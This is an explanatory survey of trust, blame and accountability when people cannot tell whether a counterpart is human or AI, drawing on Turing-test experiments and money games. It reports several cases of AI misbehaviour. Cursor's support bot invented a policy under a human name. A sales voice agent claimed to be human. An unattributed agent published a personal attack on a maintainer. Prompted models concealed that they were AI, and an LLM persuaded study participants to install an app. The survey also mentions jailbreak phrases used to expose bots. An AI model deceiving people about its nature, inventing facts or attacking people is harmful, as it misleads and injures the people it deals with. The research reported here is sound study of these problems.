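# Trust and blame when people cannot tell whether they are dealing with a human or an AI

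## What it means not to know whether a counterpart is human

People who ask for a refund, take a sales call or book a room by phone or online may now be dealing with a human, an AI system, or a human using one. Most of these AI systems run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from text to produce language. Their output reads, and increasingly sounds, like a person's, so people often cannot tell from the exchange which they are dealing with. That uncertainty affects how much they should rely on what they are told, whom they blame when it is wrong, and who bears the loss.

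In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, were logged out whenever they switched devices. Customer support replied in an email signed "Sam" that a new login policy was the reason. Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025) that Sam was a bot and had made the policy up. A year later, a radio host in Brisbane took a call from "Daniel" about property. She needed several minutes to realise that Daniel was software, according to the Australian research centre ADM+S in *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026).

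In the third case, from April 2026, a guest of a holiday rental near New York apparently suspected that the hosts, Alexis and Peter, were not writing their own messages. The guest asked them for the software's instructions and a recipe for French toast. The reply included the recipe, a remark about the property's two kitchens and an update on a disputed rebooking price. The exchange led to 404 Media's *Airbnb Hosts Don't Want to Talk to Guests Anymore*, whose reporter found several companies selling software that answers guests in a host's name.

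### Four combinations, and a mixed case

A counterpart is either a human or an AI, and the person dealing with it may believe it is either one. In two of the four possible combinations, the person is mistaken.

The familiar case is a human taken for a human, as when a customer rings a bank, a clerk answers, and whether the clerk is human never comes up. Cursor's customers took an AI for a human. The South Korean report *"회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다"…채용담당자가 놀란 이유* (김, 2026) describes an AI taken for an AI. A recruiter had texted interview invitations in the morning and got a call in the afternoon from a voice that introduced itself as an applicant's AI assistant. It asked to reschedule the interview, and the recruiter agreed.

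In the remaining case, people mistake a human for an AI, which has become a hazard of call-centre work. In *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI*, Landymore relays Bloomberg's interviews with employees of the contractor Concentrix. One of them, Jessica Lindsey, coughs or giggles to show callers that she is a person and asks what she could say to prove it, but they often shout at her and hang up. A co-worker once spent 20 minutes answering a customer's test questions about his hobbies.

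What a person has heard about the counterpart may match neither the truth nor what the person believes. *AI装真人客服电话推销 机主两个问题直接戳破* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, describes a sales call for financial products in which the man who answered asked whether he was talking to a robot. The voice insisted that it was human. It then recited a classical essay on request and instantly multiplied 432.5 by 5,467, and he laughed at it. The reverse happened at Meta, which was testing a service in which its AI agent, Muse, phones businesses for users. Human contractors placed some of the calls. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reports that one tester had shared information on the assumption that a secure AI was calling, and learned about the human only afterwards.

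| Case | What the counterpart was | How it was presented | What the person believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor support email | AI | Human, by signature | Human |
| Brisbane property call | AI | Human first name, no disclosure at first | Human, then AI |
| Chinese sales call | AI | Human, by explicit claim | AI |
| Korean interview call | AI | AI | AI |
| Concentrix calls | Human | Human | AI |
| Meta test call | Human | AI | AI |

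The columns differ often enough that researchers have to keep them separate too. An experiment that changes only the label on a message measures something different from one that swaps the counterpart behind it, even if both results are reported as "trust in AI".

The holiday rental does not fit the table, because the software acted for a real host. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) named this mixed case and defined it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. Such cases vary in magnitude, from a corrected spelling to a fully generated message, and in autonomy, from software that suggests replies for the sender to choose from to software that carries on the conversation almost alone. The definition excludes assistants such as Siri, which represent nobody. The rental software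 and the Korean applicant's assistant clearly fall under it. "Sam" is doubtful, since the bot spoke for a company but for no particular person in it.

When a message is written partly by a person and partly by an AI, a recipient who wonders whether it came from a human or an AI needs to know both who chose the words and who takes responsibility for them. Senders often don't disclose the AI's part. Hancock and colleagues cite early evidence on who gets blamed in such cases, and the findings conflict. Readers blame the writer rather than the spell-checker for spelling mistakes. But in an experiment with AI-suggested replies, people whose conversation had gone badly held their partner less responsible when the AI had been involved.

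### Trust and its calibration

The standard terms for discussing trust in machines come from human-factors research, which studies how people work with technical systems such as autopilots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine, so the definition applies even when nobody knows which it is. The paper also separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic system and still not use it because switching it on takes too long. The distinction affects how researchers can interpret evidence, because a questionnaire measures trust while a bet of real money measures reliance.

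Trust calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the trusted agent can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the agent can do. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of what the agent can do. Their example is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *CRiDiT* (2026), a recent proposal for measuring calibration while a person uses an AI system, subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust. A result near zero indicates good calibration, a clearly positive result indicates overtrust, and a clearly negative result indicates undertrust. The designer decides how close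 to zero counts as good calibration, and should set a narrower range when the stakes are higher.

All of this assumes that the person knows what kind of agent is in front of them. Suppose they do not. Let *h* be the chance that a human in this setting gives a correct answer, *a* the chance that an AI does, and *p* the chance that the counterpart is human. The warranted level of trust is then the chance that the answer is correct:

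*T* = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *a*

Suppose humans are right 80% of the time and AIs 60%. If nine counterparts in ten are human, *T* = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78. If only half are, *T* = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. This large change in the population lowers warranted trust by only eight points, because *p* affects *T* only through the difference between *h* and *a*. Each drop of 0.1 in *p* lowers *T* by a tenth of that difference, here 0.02. If humans and AIs are equally reliable, *p* has no effect. If AIs are instead right 90% of the time, the same fall in *p* raises warranted trust from 0.81 to 0.85, so someone who starts to suspect that a counterpart is an AI should trust its answer more.

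The starting value of *p* comes from the base rate, the share of counterparts in that setting that are AI, and clues then raise or lower it. If the counterpart instantly multiplies large numbers, *p* should fall close to zero. The caller's insistence on being human should hardly change *p*, because a human would say the same and an AI may too. The media scholar Jean Burgess, quoted by the ADM+S Centre, points out that a company can instruct its voice agent to stay in role. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell human from machine by conversation, measures how well people read such clues.

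The formula gives an average, which can be right even when every individual judgement is inaccurate. A person who trusts all counterparts at 0.78 in the first example is well calibrated across the population, yet overtrusts each AI by 0.18 and undertrusts each human by 0.02. If a counterpart is equally likely to be human or AI, both errors are 0.10. Such trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the precision with which trust distinguishes agents of different capability. Reliable disclosure of identity would restore resolution, which is the most it can do for calibration in this respect, and it would do nothing where *h* equals *a*.

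### Where identity makes a difference

Trust between people rests on perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) observes that only ability carries over to software reasonably well. The other two concern motive. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, propose that users think of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose objectives come from the organisation that deploys it. On this view, a chatbot's friendly manner is poor evidence of goodwill.

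That warning about chatbots is sound, but it is a weaker argument for a difference between chatbots and people, because human sales staff also serve their employer's aims. Burgess compares the voice agent to call-centre workers who must stick to a script, and the Concentrix employees Landymore describes risk their jobs if they depart from theirs. In such settings, a customer may learn more about motive from knowing who runs the call than from knowing whether the speaker is human. The Korean case shows a difference in motive more clearly. The assistant did its job, so reliability was not at issue, but the recruiter took the call as a sign that the applicant could not be bothered to phone. The Meta tester had trusted the AI with information more than a human.

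Whether a counterpart is human or an AI affects how much people should trust it only where the two differ in reliability, motive or answerability, meaning whether someone can be called on to explain and answer for what happened. Where humans and AIs differ in none of these, a person who mistakes one for the other still trusts the counterpart the right amount. They may resent the deception even though it did not distort their trust.

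### Blame, accountability and liability

Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the airline's rules do not allow. The customer buys a ticket because of this promise, and the airline refuses to pay. Goldman mentions that Air Canada's chatbot made a similar promise.

Blame is the judgement that someone or something is at fault. The customer may blame the chatbot, the airline, the firm that supplied the software, or themselves for not checking. People can blame without following any procedure, and they can blame something that cannot respond.

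Accountability needs a procedure. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the refund case, the actor might be the airline's head of customer service and the forum a regulator or the customer who complained. An actor can give an account without accepting blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a justification, which denies that the conduct was faulty, from an excuse, which concedes the fault but rejects the blame. The manager could answer the customer with a justification, by showing that the promise matched the rules published that day, or with an excuse, by conceding that the promise was wrong but explaining that it resulted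 from a fault in the supplier's software that the airline could not have foreseen.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty. The airline might owe the money even if none of its employees did anything blameworthy, and a customer with good reason to be angry might have no legal claim. The chatbot cannot owe anything. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) frames the choice as whether the company or the user should bear liability when a chatbot's words cause harm.

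A clerk and a chatbot that each answer four in five refund questions correctly are equally reliable, but what happens after a wrong answer may differ. According to Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, accountability requires a forum that can request information from an agent, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. All three are possible with a clerk. A chatbot can produce an explanation on request, but as Nguyen and colleagues point out, nobody can sue it, punish it or make it feel remorse. People who expect to answer for a mistake also take steps to avoid it.

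If *r* is the probability that an answer is right and *c* is the probability that a wrong answer gets corrected, the customer gets the correct outcome with probability *r* + (1 − *r*) × *c*. Suppose *r* is 0.8 for both the clerk and the chatbot, but *c* is 0.5 for the clerk and 0.1 for the chatbot. The probability of a correct outcome is then 0.90 with the clerk and 0.82 with the chatbot, so a customer would be right to prefer the clerk even though both make mistakes equally often.

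However, *c* need not be low for AI. It depends largely on whether the customer can find a person or company behind the system. Guesty, a rental software vendor, told 404 Media that the host remains responsible for communicating with guests, and Cursor's co-founder publicly apologised for the bot's email. A person posting on a forum under a pseudonym may be harder to hold accountable than the host or Cursor. But a false identity can misdirect a complaint, as it would for a Cursor customer who wanted an explanation from Sam, who did not exist.

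People may also be unable to find any human behind an AI agent, at least for a while. Nguyen and colleagues examine an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents, which submitted code to the Python library matplotlib. When the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had a blog and accounts on GitHub and X under an identity that passed for human, and nobody could identify its operator for over a week. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described an agent "of unknown ownership"; the operator later came forward. Until then, people could address only the agent, which could not bear consequences. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mainly in discussions that linked directly to its blog. Because there was a human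 to hold to account, even though people could not find them, this case is easier than what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which an AI causes harm and no human seems to meet the conditions for being responsible.

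## Turing-test experiments: how often people mistake AI for human, and humans for AI

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge, now usually called the interrogator, exchanges typed messages with hidden witnesses and tries to tell the human from the machine. If interrogators cannot do so reliably, the machine passes. Philosophers still dispute whether passing would show intelligence, but the results also measure how often people mistake a machine for a human or a human for a machine.

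### One witness or two

In the two-party version of the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human, much as a customer in a support chat might. This design measures separately how often people accept a machine as human and how often they reject a human as a machine. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such tests. In one, interrogators accepted GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as human in 49.7% of games. They accepted actual humans in only 66%, so they mistook humans for machines about a third of the time. In the other, an online game called *Human or Not?*, more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a human or a bot. Players were right in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against bots.

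The verdicts in this design do not separate what interrogators noticed from what they expected. Even if both read the clues equally well, a trusting interrogator judges almost every partner to be human, including machines, while a suspicious one judges many humans to be machines.

The three-party version removes most of that problem. The interrogator talks to a human and a machine at the same time, knows that there is one of each, and has to pick the human, so guessing is right 50% of the time. But each wrong choice combines the two errors, because the interrogator takes the machine for the human and the human for the machine. If a machine is picked as the human in 60% of its games, it may have been convincing or the human witnesses may have been unconvincing. The figure also does not show how many interrogators would have suspected either witness of being a machine if they had met it alone.

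### GPT-4.5 against real people

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025; published in *PNAS* in May 2026) reports a three-party test with 284 people. They were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, some as interrogator and some as human witness. Interrogators chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI on a split screen, then said which they thought was human, how confident they were and why. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

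The main machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The researchers tested each with two sets of instructions. In the short version, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The longer version added a persona prompt, an instruction to play a particular human character, in this case a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who writes very short messages with some slang and no full stops, and who does not know much about the world. The software delayed every reply by about as long as a person would need to read, think and type. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with only the short instructions, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

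The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

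Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 185 of 254 games (73%). If they had been unable to tell the two apart, the figure would have been about 50%, so they did notice a difference but misinterpreted it. One interrogator was 87% sure of having found the human because GPT-4.5 had "human vibes" and the real person had "human imitation vibes".

LLaMa's 56% supports a weaker conclusion. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing unless interrogators pick it as the human significantly less than half the time, so a model can pass because the interrogators are careless. They included ELIZA, a crude program from the 1960s, as a check against this. Interrogators picked ELIZA over a live human in only 23% of games, so most were attentive enough to catch it. Some who picked it explained that the witness had been too rude or sarcastic for an AI. They apparently pictured AI as a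 polite assistant and took anything unlike that for a person.

Students did better than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask each other about lunch spots on campus or the latest slang. They still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human in 69% of games.

Longer conversations seem to help interrogators only a little. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a repeat of the test with 205 new Prolific participants, 15-minute conversations and the newer GPT-5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Since everyone in this round came from Prolific, the fair comparison is with the Prolific workers in the first study, who picked LLaMa 65% of the time and ELIZA 27%. Both figures fell by about ten points, which may be due to the extra ten minutes or a different sample. GPT-5 scored well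 below GPT-4.5's 76%, but the model and the conversation length both changed, so it is unclear which caused the difference.

### Someone has to ask for the deception

A description that people wrote raised the rate at which GPT-4.5 was mistaken for a human from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen chose it after testing five prompts and seven models and keeping the combinations that fooled players best. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen remarks that the models can appear human but seem less able to work out what that takes.

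Jones and Bergen consider whether credit for a pass belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, and call this "a distinction without a difference". They argue that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model, and that ELIZA's few successes were also due to its programmers. This is convincing as an argument about what the software can do, but the distinction matters more when deciding who should answer for a deception. Someone decided, through a prompt or training, that the software should pass as a person. Even the short instructions set that goal, so the 36% does not show how often people would mistake an ordinary assistant for a human if nobody had told it to pretend.

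Prompting a model to pass as human no longer takes much skill. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a three-party test run in Finnish in May 2026. The researchers described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed a Finnish student or worker between 18 and 35 who writes in incomplete sentences, hesitates, forgets details and, if asked, claims to be human. The researchers added only a limit that matched the length of each answer to the human's. The model therefore supplied the persona, which Bergen had thought it might not manage, but people still had to request it and put it to use.

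Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that Finns would identify the model, because models learn from far less Finnish text than English and spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Yet in 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, the judges' final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%, so the test cannot rule out moderate skill. It also had no weak opponent like ELIZA to show that these judges could identify any machine. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the American findings depend on English.

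### Clues that help and clues that mislead

Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61% of games, and probed opinions, feelings or humour in 50%. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or tried a jailbreak, a message designed to make a model drop its instructions, such as an order to ignore all earlier ones. The holiday guest who asked the hosts for a French toast recipe was using the same kind of trick. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Since interrogators chose their own methods, and few tried the odd ones, the people who thought of a jailbreak may already have been better judges.

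People most often explained their verdicts by citing writing style (27% of reasons) and the flow of the conversation (23%), and many reported only a gut feeling. But verdicts were more accurate when they were based on how directly the witness handled questions, or on something the witness did not know. Not knowing something now suggests that a witness is human, because LLMs have some information about almost every subject. To hide this clue, the persona prompt instructed the model not to show much knowledge.

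In the Finnish test, relying on style misled the judges. Of the 178 verdicts they gave during play, 58 rested on language, and these were wrong more often than right. In 23 cases the judge took colloquial Finnish as evidence of a human writer; two of those verdicts were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen note that in older imitation games, where a human outsider tried to pass as a member of some group, language was the most reliable clue because the outsider made mistakes. LLMs have reversed this, and the Finnish judges had not adjusted. Verdicts based on knowledge of what LLMs can and cannot do were the most accurate, though there were only 24 of them and the advantage fell just short of statistical significance.

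People can still use older clues to spot weaker models. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 LLM agents into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time, without saying how many in each room were human. At the end everyone, including the LLMs, had to name the humans. The people were 72% accurate. As the researchers describe it, an answer counted as correct only if it named every human and nobody else, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The agents ran on small, freely available models. Their messages were more than three times as long as the humans' average of five words, and they sent about three and a half times as many messages and made half as many spelling mistakes. Thirteen of the 17 people worked in computing, so other groups of friends or colleagues might do worse. The paper's text and one of its captions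 are inconsistent about whether two of the error measures refer to humans or to AIs, so it is unclear how often people in these rooms mistook each other for AIs.

It is unclear whether experience with AI helps people tell it from humans. In Jones and Bergen's test, neither knowledge of LLMs nor daily chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. In a study of synthetic speech, described next, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%. The results may differ because synthetic speech has flaws that people can learn to hear, whereas a good persona prompt removes the flaws that experienced chatbot users look for.

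### How often an accusation is right

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and answer in speech, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Volunteers recorded conversations with the systems in English and Chinese, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long. Then 397 players of an online game listened to these and to conversations between people, and judged whether the second speaker was human. This resembles a two-party Turing test, except that the judges only listened and could not ask questions.

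All nine systems failed. Listeners took them for human in 7% to 31% of cases, even though the researchers had discarded recordings in which a system identified itself and had evened out the pauses between turns. When annotators rated the recordings in detail, the systems came close to people in memory and logic but fell short in sound and manner. They had a mechanical rhythm, weak or misplaced stress, no breathing or "um", stiff sentences that sounded written, and too much praise and agreement. Voice-cloning software that read out prepared dialogues did better, at 36%.

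Li and colleagues report both kinds of error, which makes it possible to estimate how often people are right when they conclude that a counterpart is a machine. A three-party test does not allow this estimate. Listeners correctly identified 70% of the human dialogues and 84% of the machine ones. Suppose a listener with the same accuracy takes 1,000 calls, 10% of them from machines. The listener would correctly identify 84 of the 100 machines, but would also mistake 270 of the 900 humans for machines. Of the 354 callers judged to be machines, only 24% would actually be machines.

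In general, if *q* is the share of machines, *s* the share of machines that the listener recognises and *k* the share of humans, the chance that an accusation is right is

*q* × *s* / (*q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *k*))

If half the callers are machines, the same listener spots 420 of 500 machines and wrongly accuses 150 of 500 humans of being machines, so 74% of the accusations are right. This share is higher because more of the callers are machines and fewer are human, not because the listener has become more perceptive.

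| | 10% machines | 50% machines |
|---|---|---|
| Accusations that are right | 24% | 74% |
| Verdicts of "human" that are right | 98% | 81% |
| All verdicts that are right | 71% | 77% |
| Right verdicts if the listener always says "human" | 90% | 50% |

At the lower base rate, a person who never suspects anybody is right more often than one who judges by how callers sound. Accusations become more likely to be right than wrong only once machines make up about 26% of callers. Suspicion can still be sensible where machines are rare, because believing a fraudulent machine may do far more harm than offending a person. But most of the harm from suspicion then falls on people, such as call-centre workers whom customers mistake for bots.

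The figures depend on how well listeners recognise humans. In English, they recognised 87% of human speakers. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the listener wrongly calls 117 of the 900 humans machines, and only 42% of all the listener's accusations are right. The game may also have made listeners more suspicious, since around two-thirds of the clips had an artificial second speaker. People who rarely meet a machine on the phone would probably accuse fewer humans and miss more machines.

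### Software as the judge

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games, asking it which conversation in each pair had the human witness. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in the wording, did best and was right for 89% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right for 78% and GPT-5.5 for 76%. The human interrogators in the same games were right 55% of the time.

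The persona prompt misled the LLMs much as it had misled people. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time without the prompt and 59% with it. GPT-5.5 dropped from 93% to 58%, and the human interrogators from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy held steady with the prompt, but it did little better than chance against ELIZA (59%), which both LLMs identified as a machine every time. GPTZero seems to detect traces of LLM writing in particular, so it can miss machines that work differently.

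These numbers somewhat overstate how well the software would perform in ordinary use. The best AI judges were newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on similar output, and the interrogators in the transcripts were asking questions meant to expose a machine. Most people with a suspicious chat also have no second conversation to compare it with. When GPTZero had to classify one conversation at a time, its accuracy was 77%.

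In two experiments, AI judges were worse than people at telling humans from AI. In the chat rooms that Di Maio and colleagues set up, LLM agents were right 47% of the time and humans 72%, and the agents tended to mistake other AIs for humans. Nine general-purpose models that judged the speech recordings averaged 45%, while human listeners reached 73%. Li and colleagues then trained a model specifically for the task, and it recognised 95% of the human dialogues and 97% of the machine ones. Even so, if 100 of 1,000 calls came from machines, that detector would correctly flag 97 of them but also flag 45 human calls, so almost a third of the flagged calls would be human.

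### A week with a counterpart that nobody questioned

All of these judges knew that they were looking for a machine, but the participants in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) did not. Romance scammers build an emotional bond by text message before they ask for money, and the researchers wanted to know whether an LLM could win that kind of trust. They invited volunteers, mainly from a university community, to a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer expected to chat with two people for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days, but one of the two was an LLM. An ethics board had approved the deception, the chats stayed platonic, and the researchers explained everything at the end. Twenty-two people completed the week.

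Participants trusted the LLM more than the human partner. The difference was significant on the average of three questionnaires about trust and connection (*p* = 0.007) and clearest for emotional trust (*p* = 0.004). The LLM's lead in perceived reliability was not significant (*p* = 0.076). On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The LLM persuaded 46% of participants (ten people) and the human 18% (four people). In Lee and See's terms, trust had therefore turned into reliance.

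Participants thought both partners were human, so this result does not show that people prefer AI. The partners behaved differently. Participants described the LLM as a good listener and pleasant company, and they sent it most of their messages. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their job, so it may not have been hard to seem more attentive than they did. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the LLM recommended a productivity tool, which may explain some of the gap in compliance. With 22 participants, the percentages are also rough.

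When the researchers revealed that one of the partners had been an LLM, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. During the week, some had briefly wondered about the LLM, usually because it seemed so knowledgeable, but nearly all of them had decided it was human. One had asked whether the partner was using AI to write the answers, and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. When the LLM forgot a name or introduced itself a second time, people accepted its apology for being forgetful.

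Gressel and colleagues attribute the sudden accuracy to hindsight bias, the tendency to find something obvious once one knows it. That explains why a forgotten name came to look like evidence, but not why people identified the right partner, since both partners must have done odd things over a week. A simpler explanation is that the news changed the task. Until then, each participant had been in a two-party test without knowing it. Afterwards, they knew that exactly one partner was a machine, and they could compare it with the human by thinking back over a week of messages. They had already seen most of the evidence, but had been given no reason to review it.

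Asking the LLM directly would not have given them that reason. In a separate check, the researchers gave three commercial models the same instruction to stay in character, then asked in five different ways whether they were an AI, 20 times each. None of the models ever disclosed that it was an AI.

Wellyanto and colleagues also kept the AI secret, in a setting that should have been harder for the machine. They built a system to imitate a member of their own team, using ten years of his messages. Twenty of his friends then chatted with two players and had to say which was really him. They had reason to watch for an impostor, but they expected a human one. In 20 games between the man and the system, the friends picked the system seven times, but 20 games are too few to distinguish that result from guessing. When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, six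 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, so fewer may have suspected an AI unprompted. The other 14, who had known the man for years, reported no such suspicion.

### From the test to ordinary conversation

Most of the models in these experiments, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, have since been replaced by newer ones. The poor performance of the speech systems is probably the most outdated finding, because Li and colleagues had collected all their judgements by September 2025 and the faults they found were mostly in the sound of the voice. People's expectations also change, and if it became widely known that LLMs write convincing slang, the Finnish judges' mistake would become rarer.

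The win rates also come from a particular kind of conversation, in which Jones and Bergen's witnesses chatted with strangers in what looked like a messaging app. A bored 19-year-old who barely answers is believable in that setting but would be implausible at a bank's help desk. Nobody has shown that a persona can be as effective where the counterpart has to be knowledgeable, polite and thorough, as people expect both an AI and a good clerk to be.

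The largest difference is that interrogators in a Turing test know a machine is present, have nothing to do except look for it, and face no consequences for a false accusation. A customer with a billing problem is thinking about the bill and will probably miss more machines, so the tests are likely to understate how often people take an undisclosed AI for a human. The romance-scam study and the imitation of a friend both suggest this, although each had only about 20 participants. Customers will probably also accuse fewer humans, at least until something makes them think of AI. The two-party figure of 66% and the speech study's 70% come from people who were thinking about AI from the start.

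## Games with money at stake, where the partner may be human or AI

A Turing test measures whether people can identify a counterpart. Economic games can measure how people treat one they cannot identify, by having them make choices that win or lose real money. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) points out that most research on trust in AI still uses questionnaires. Respondents risk no money by saying they trust a system, whereas players who send money to an untrustworthy partner lose it. But some people send money out of generosity or a taste for risk, so the amount sent is not a pure measure of trust. Researchers therefore learn most by comparing how people treat different partners in the same game.

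In the trust game, a sender can pass money to a partner, and the experimenter triples it before the partner decides how much to return. The sender profits only if the partner returns enough, so the amount sent measures trust and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if both defect.

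People typically send about half of what they have in a trust game, according to *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025). In a one-off game, players who cared only about their own earnings and expected the same of others would send nothing.

### Five games with ChatGPT as a stand-in

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) directly tested uncertainty about whether a human or an AI was deciding. Of its 3,552 participants in the UK, about 2,900 played the games, and the rest later tried to identify which decisions were ChatGPT's. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide in place of one player. That player still received the earnings, so the outcome affected a real person even when ChatGPT made the choice. The researchers had collected ChatGPT's decisions in advance from its January 2023 version.

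The experiment had three main conditions. In the first, ChatGPT decided for one player (the supported player) at random half the time. The other player made two choices, one for if the human decided and one for if ChatGPT did. In the second, the supported player chose whether to delegate to ChatGPT, and the other player again made two choices. In the third, the supported player could delegate secretly, so the other player made a single choice without knowing whether the human or ChatGPT was deciding. Dvorak and colleagues ran each condition with and without personalisation, making six treatments. With personalisation, ChatGPT imitated the supported player's stated preferences, but this did not change how people responded.

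Besides the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, participants played three other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split ten units of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. In the stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone earns very little. In the coordination game, both players try to pick the same planet from a list of five, and most people pick Earth.

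| Decision | Facing a human | Facing ChatGPT | ChatGPT in the same role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sent money | 74% | 62% | Often sent it |
| Trust game: returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 | Returned little |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% | Always cooperated |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% | Always cooperated |
| Coordination: picked Earth | 69% | 60% | Rarely picked it |
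| Ultimatum: offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | Offered more than people did |
| Ultimatum: lowest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 | Accepted less than people did |

Dvorak and colleagues scaled each of these decisions from 0 to 1 and averaged them into an index, which they called a welfare index in their preprint and a payoff index in the published paper. Higher scores stand for choices that tend to raise the players' earnings. Players scored 0.69 when they knew they faced a human's decision, 0.65 when they knew they faced ChatGPT's, and 0.71 when they did not know which they faced. Uncertainty therefore did not lower scores as knowing they faced ChatGPT did.

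Supported players delegated 38% of their decisions to ChatGPT when their partner would know and 41% when it was secret. The difference is small but statistically significant, and some players may have expected their partner to react worse if they delegated openly. Both figures probably overstate how much people wanted ChatGPT's judgement, because players who delegated did not have to write a short justification.

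### Treating an unknown partner as human

If players had weighed both possibilities, their score towards an unknown partner should have fallen between their scores towards humans and towards ChatGPT. In the condition with open delegation, those scores were 0.71 and 0.63. With 41% of decisions delegated, a mixture would give

0.59 × 0.71 + 0.41 × 0.63 = 0.68

The actual score was 0.71, the same as towards a known human. The gap of 0.03 from the benchmark is small, but with about 500 people in each group it is unlikely to be chance. In every game, choices towards unknown partners resembled those towards humans. Players also knew that others might delegate, and afterwards rated the likelihood at an average of 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. If they believed that 60% of decisions were delegated, the benchmark would fall to 0.66.

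The benchmark assumes that people adjust their behaviour in proportion to the odds, which is hard to do in a yes-or-no decision. Someone who would trust a human but not ChatGPT must either trust or not, and could reasonably trust as long as the partner is more likely to be human. If everyone reasoned this way, a score of 0.71 would not be a mistake at 41% delegation. The calculation also applies one delegation rate to all the games, although secret delegation ranged from 28% in the stag hunt to 55% for the sender's choice in the trust game.

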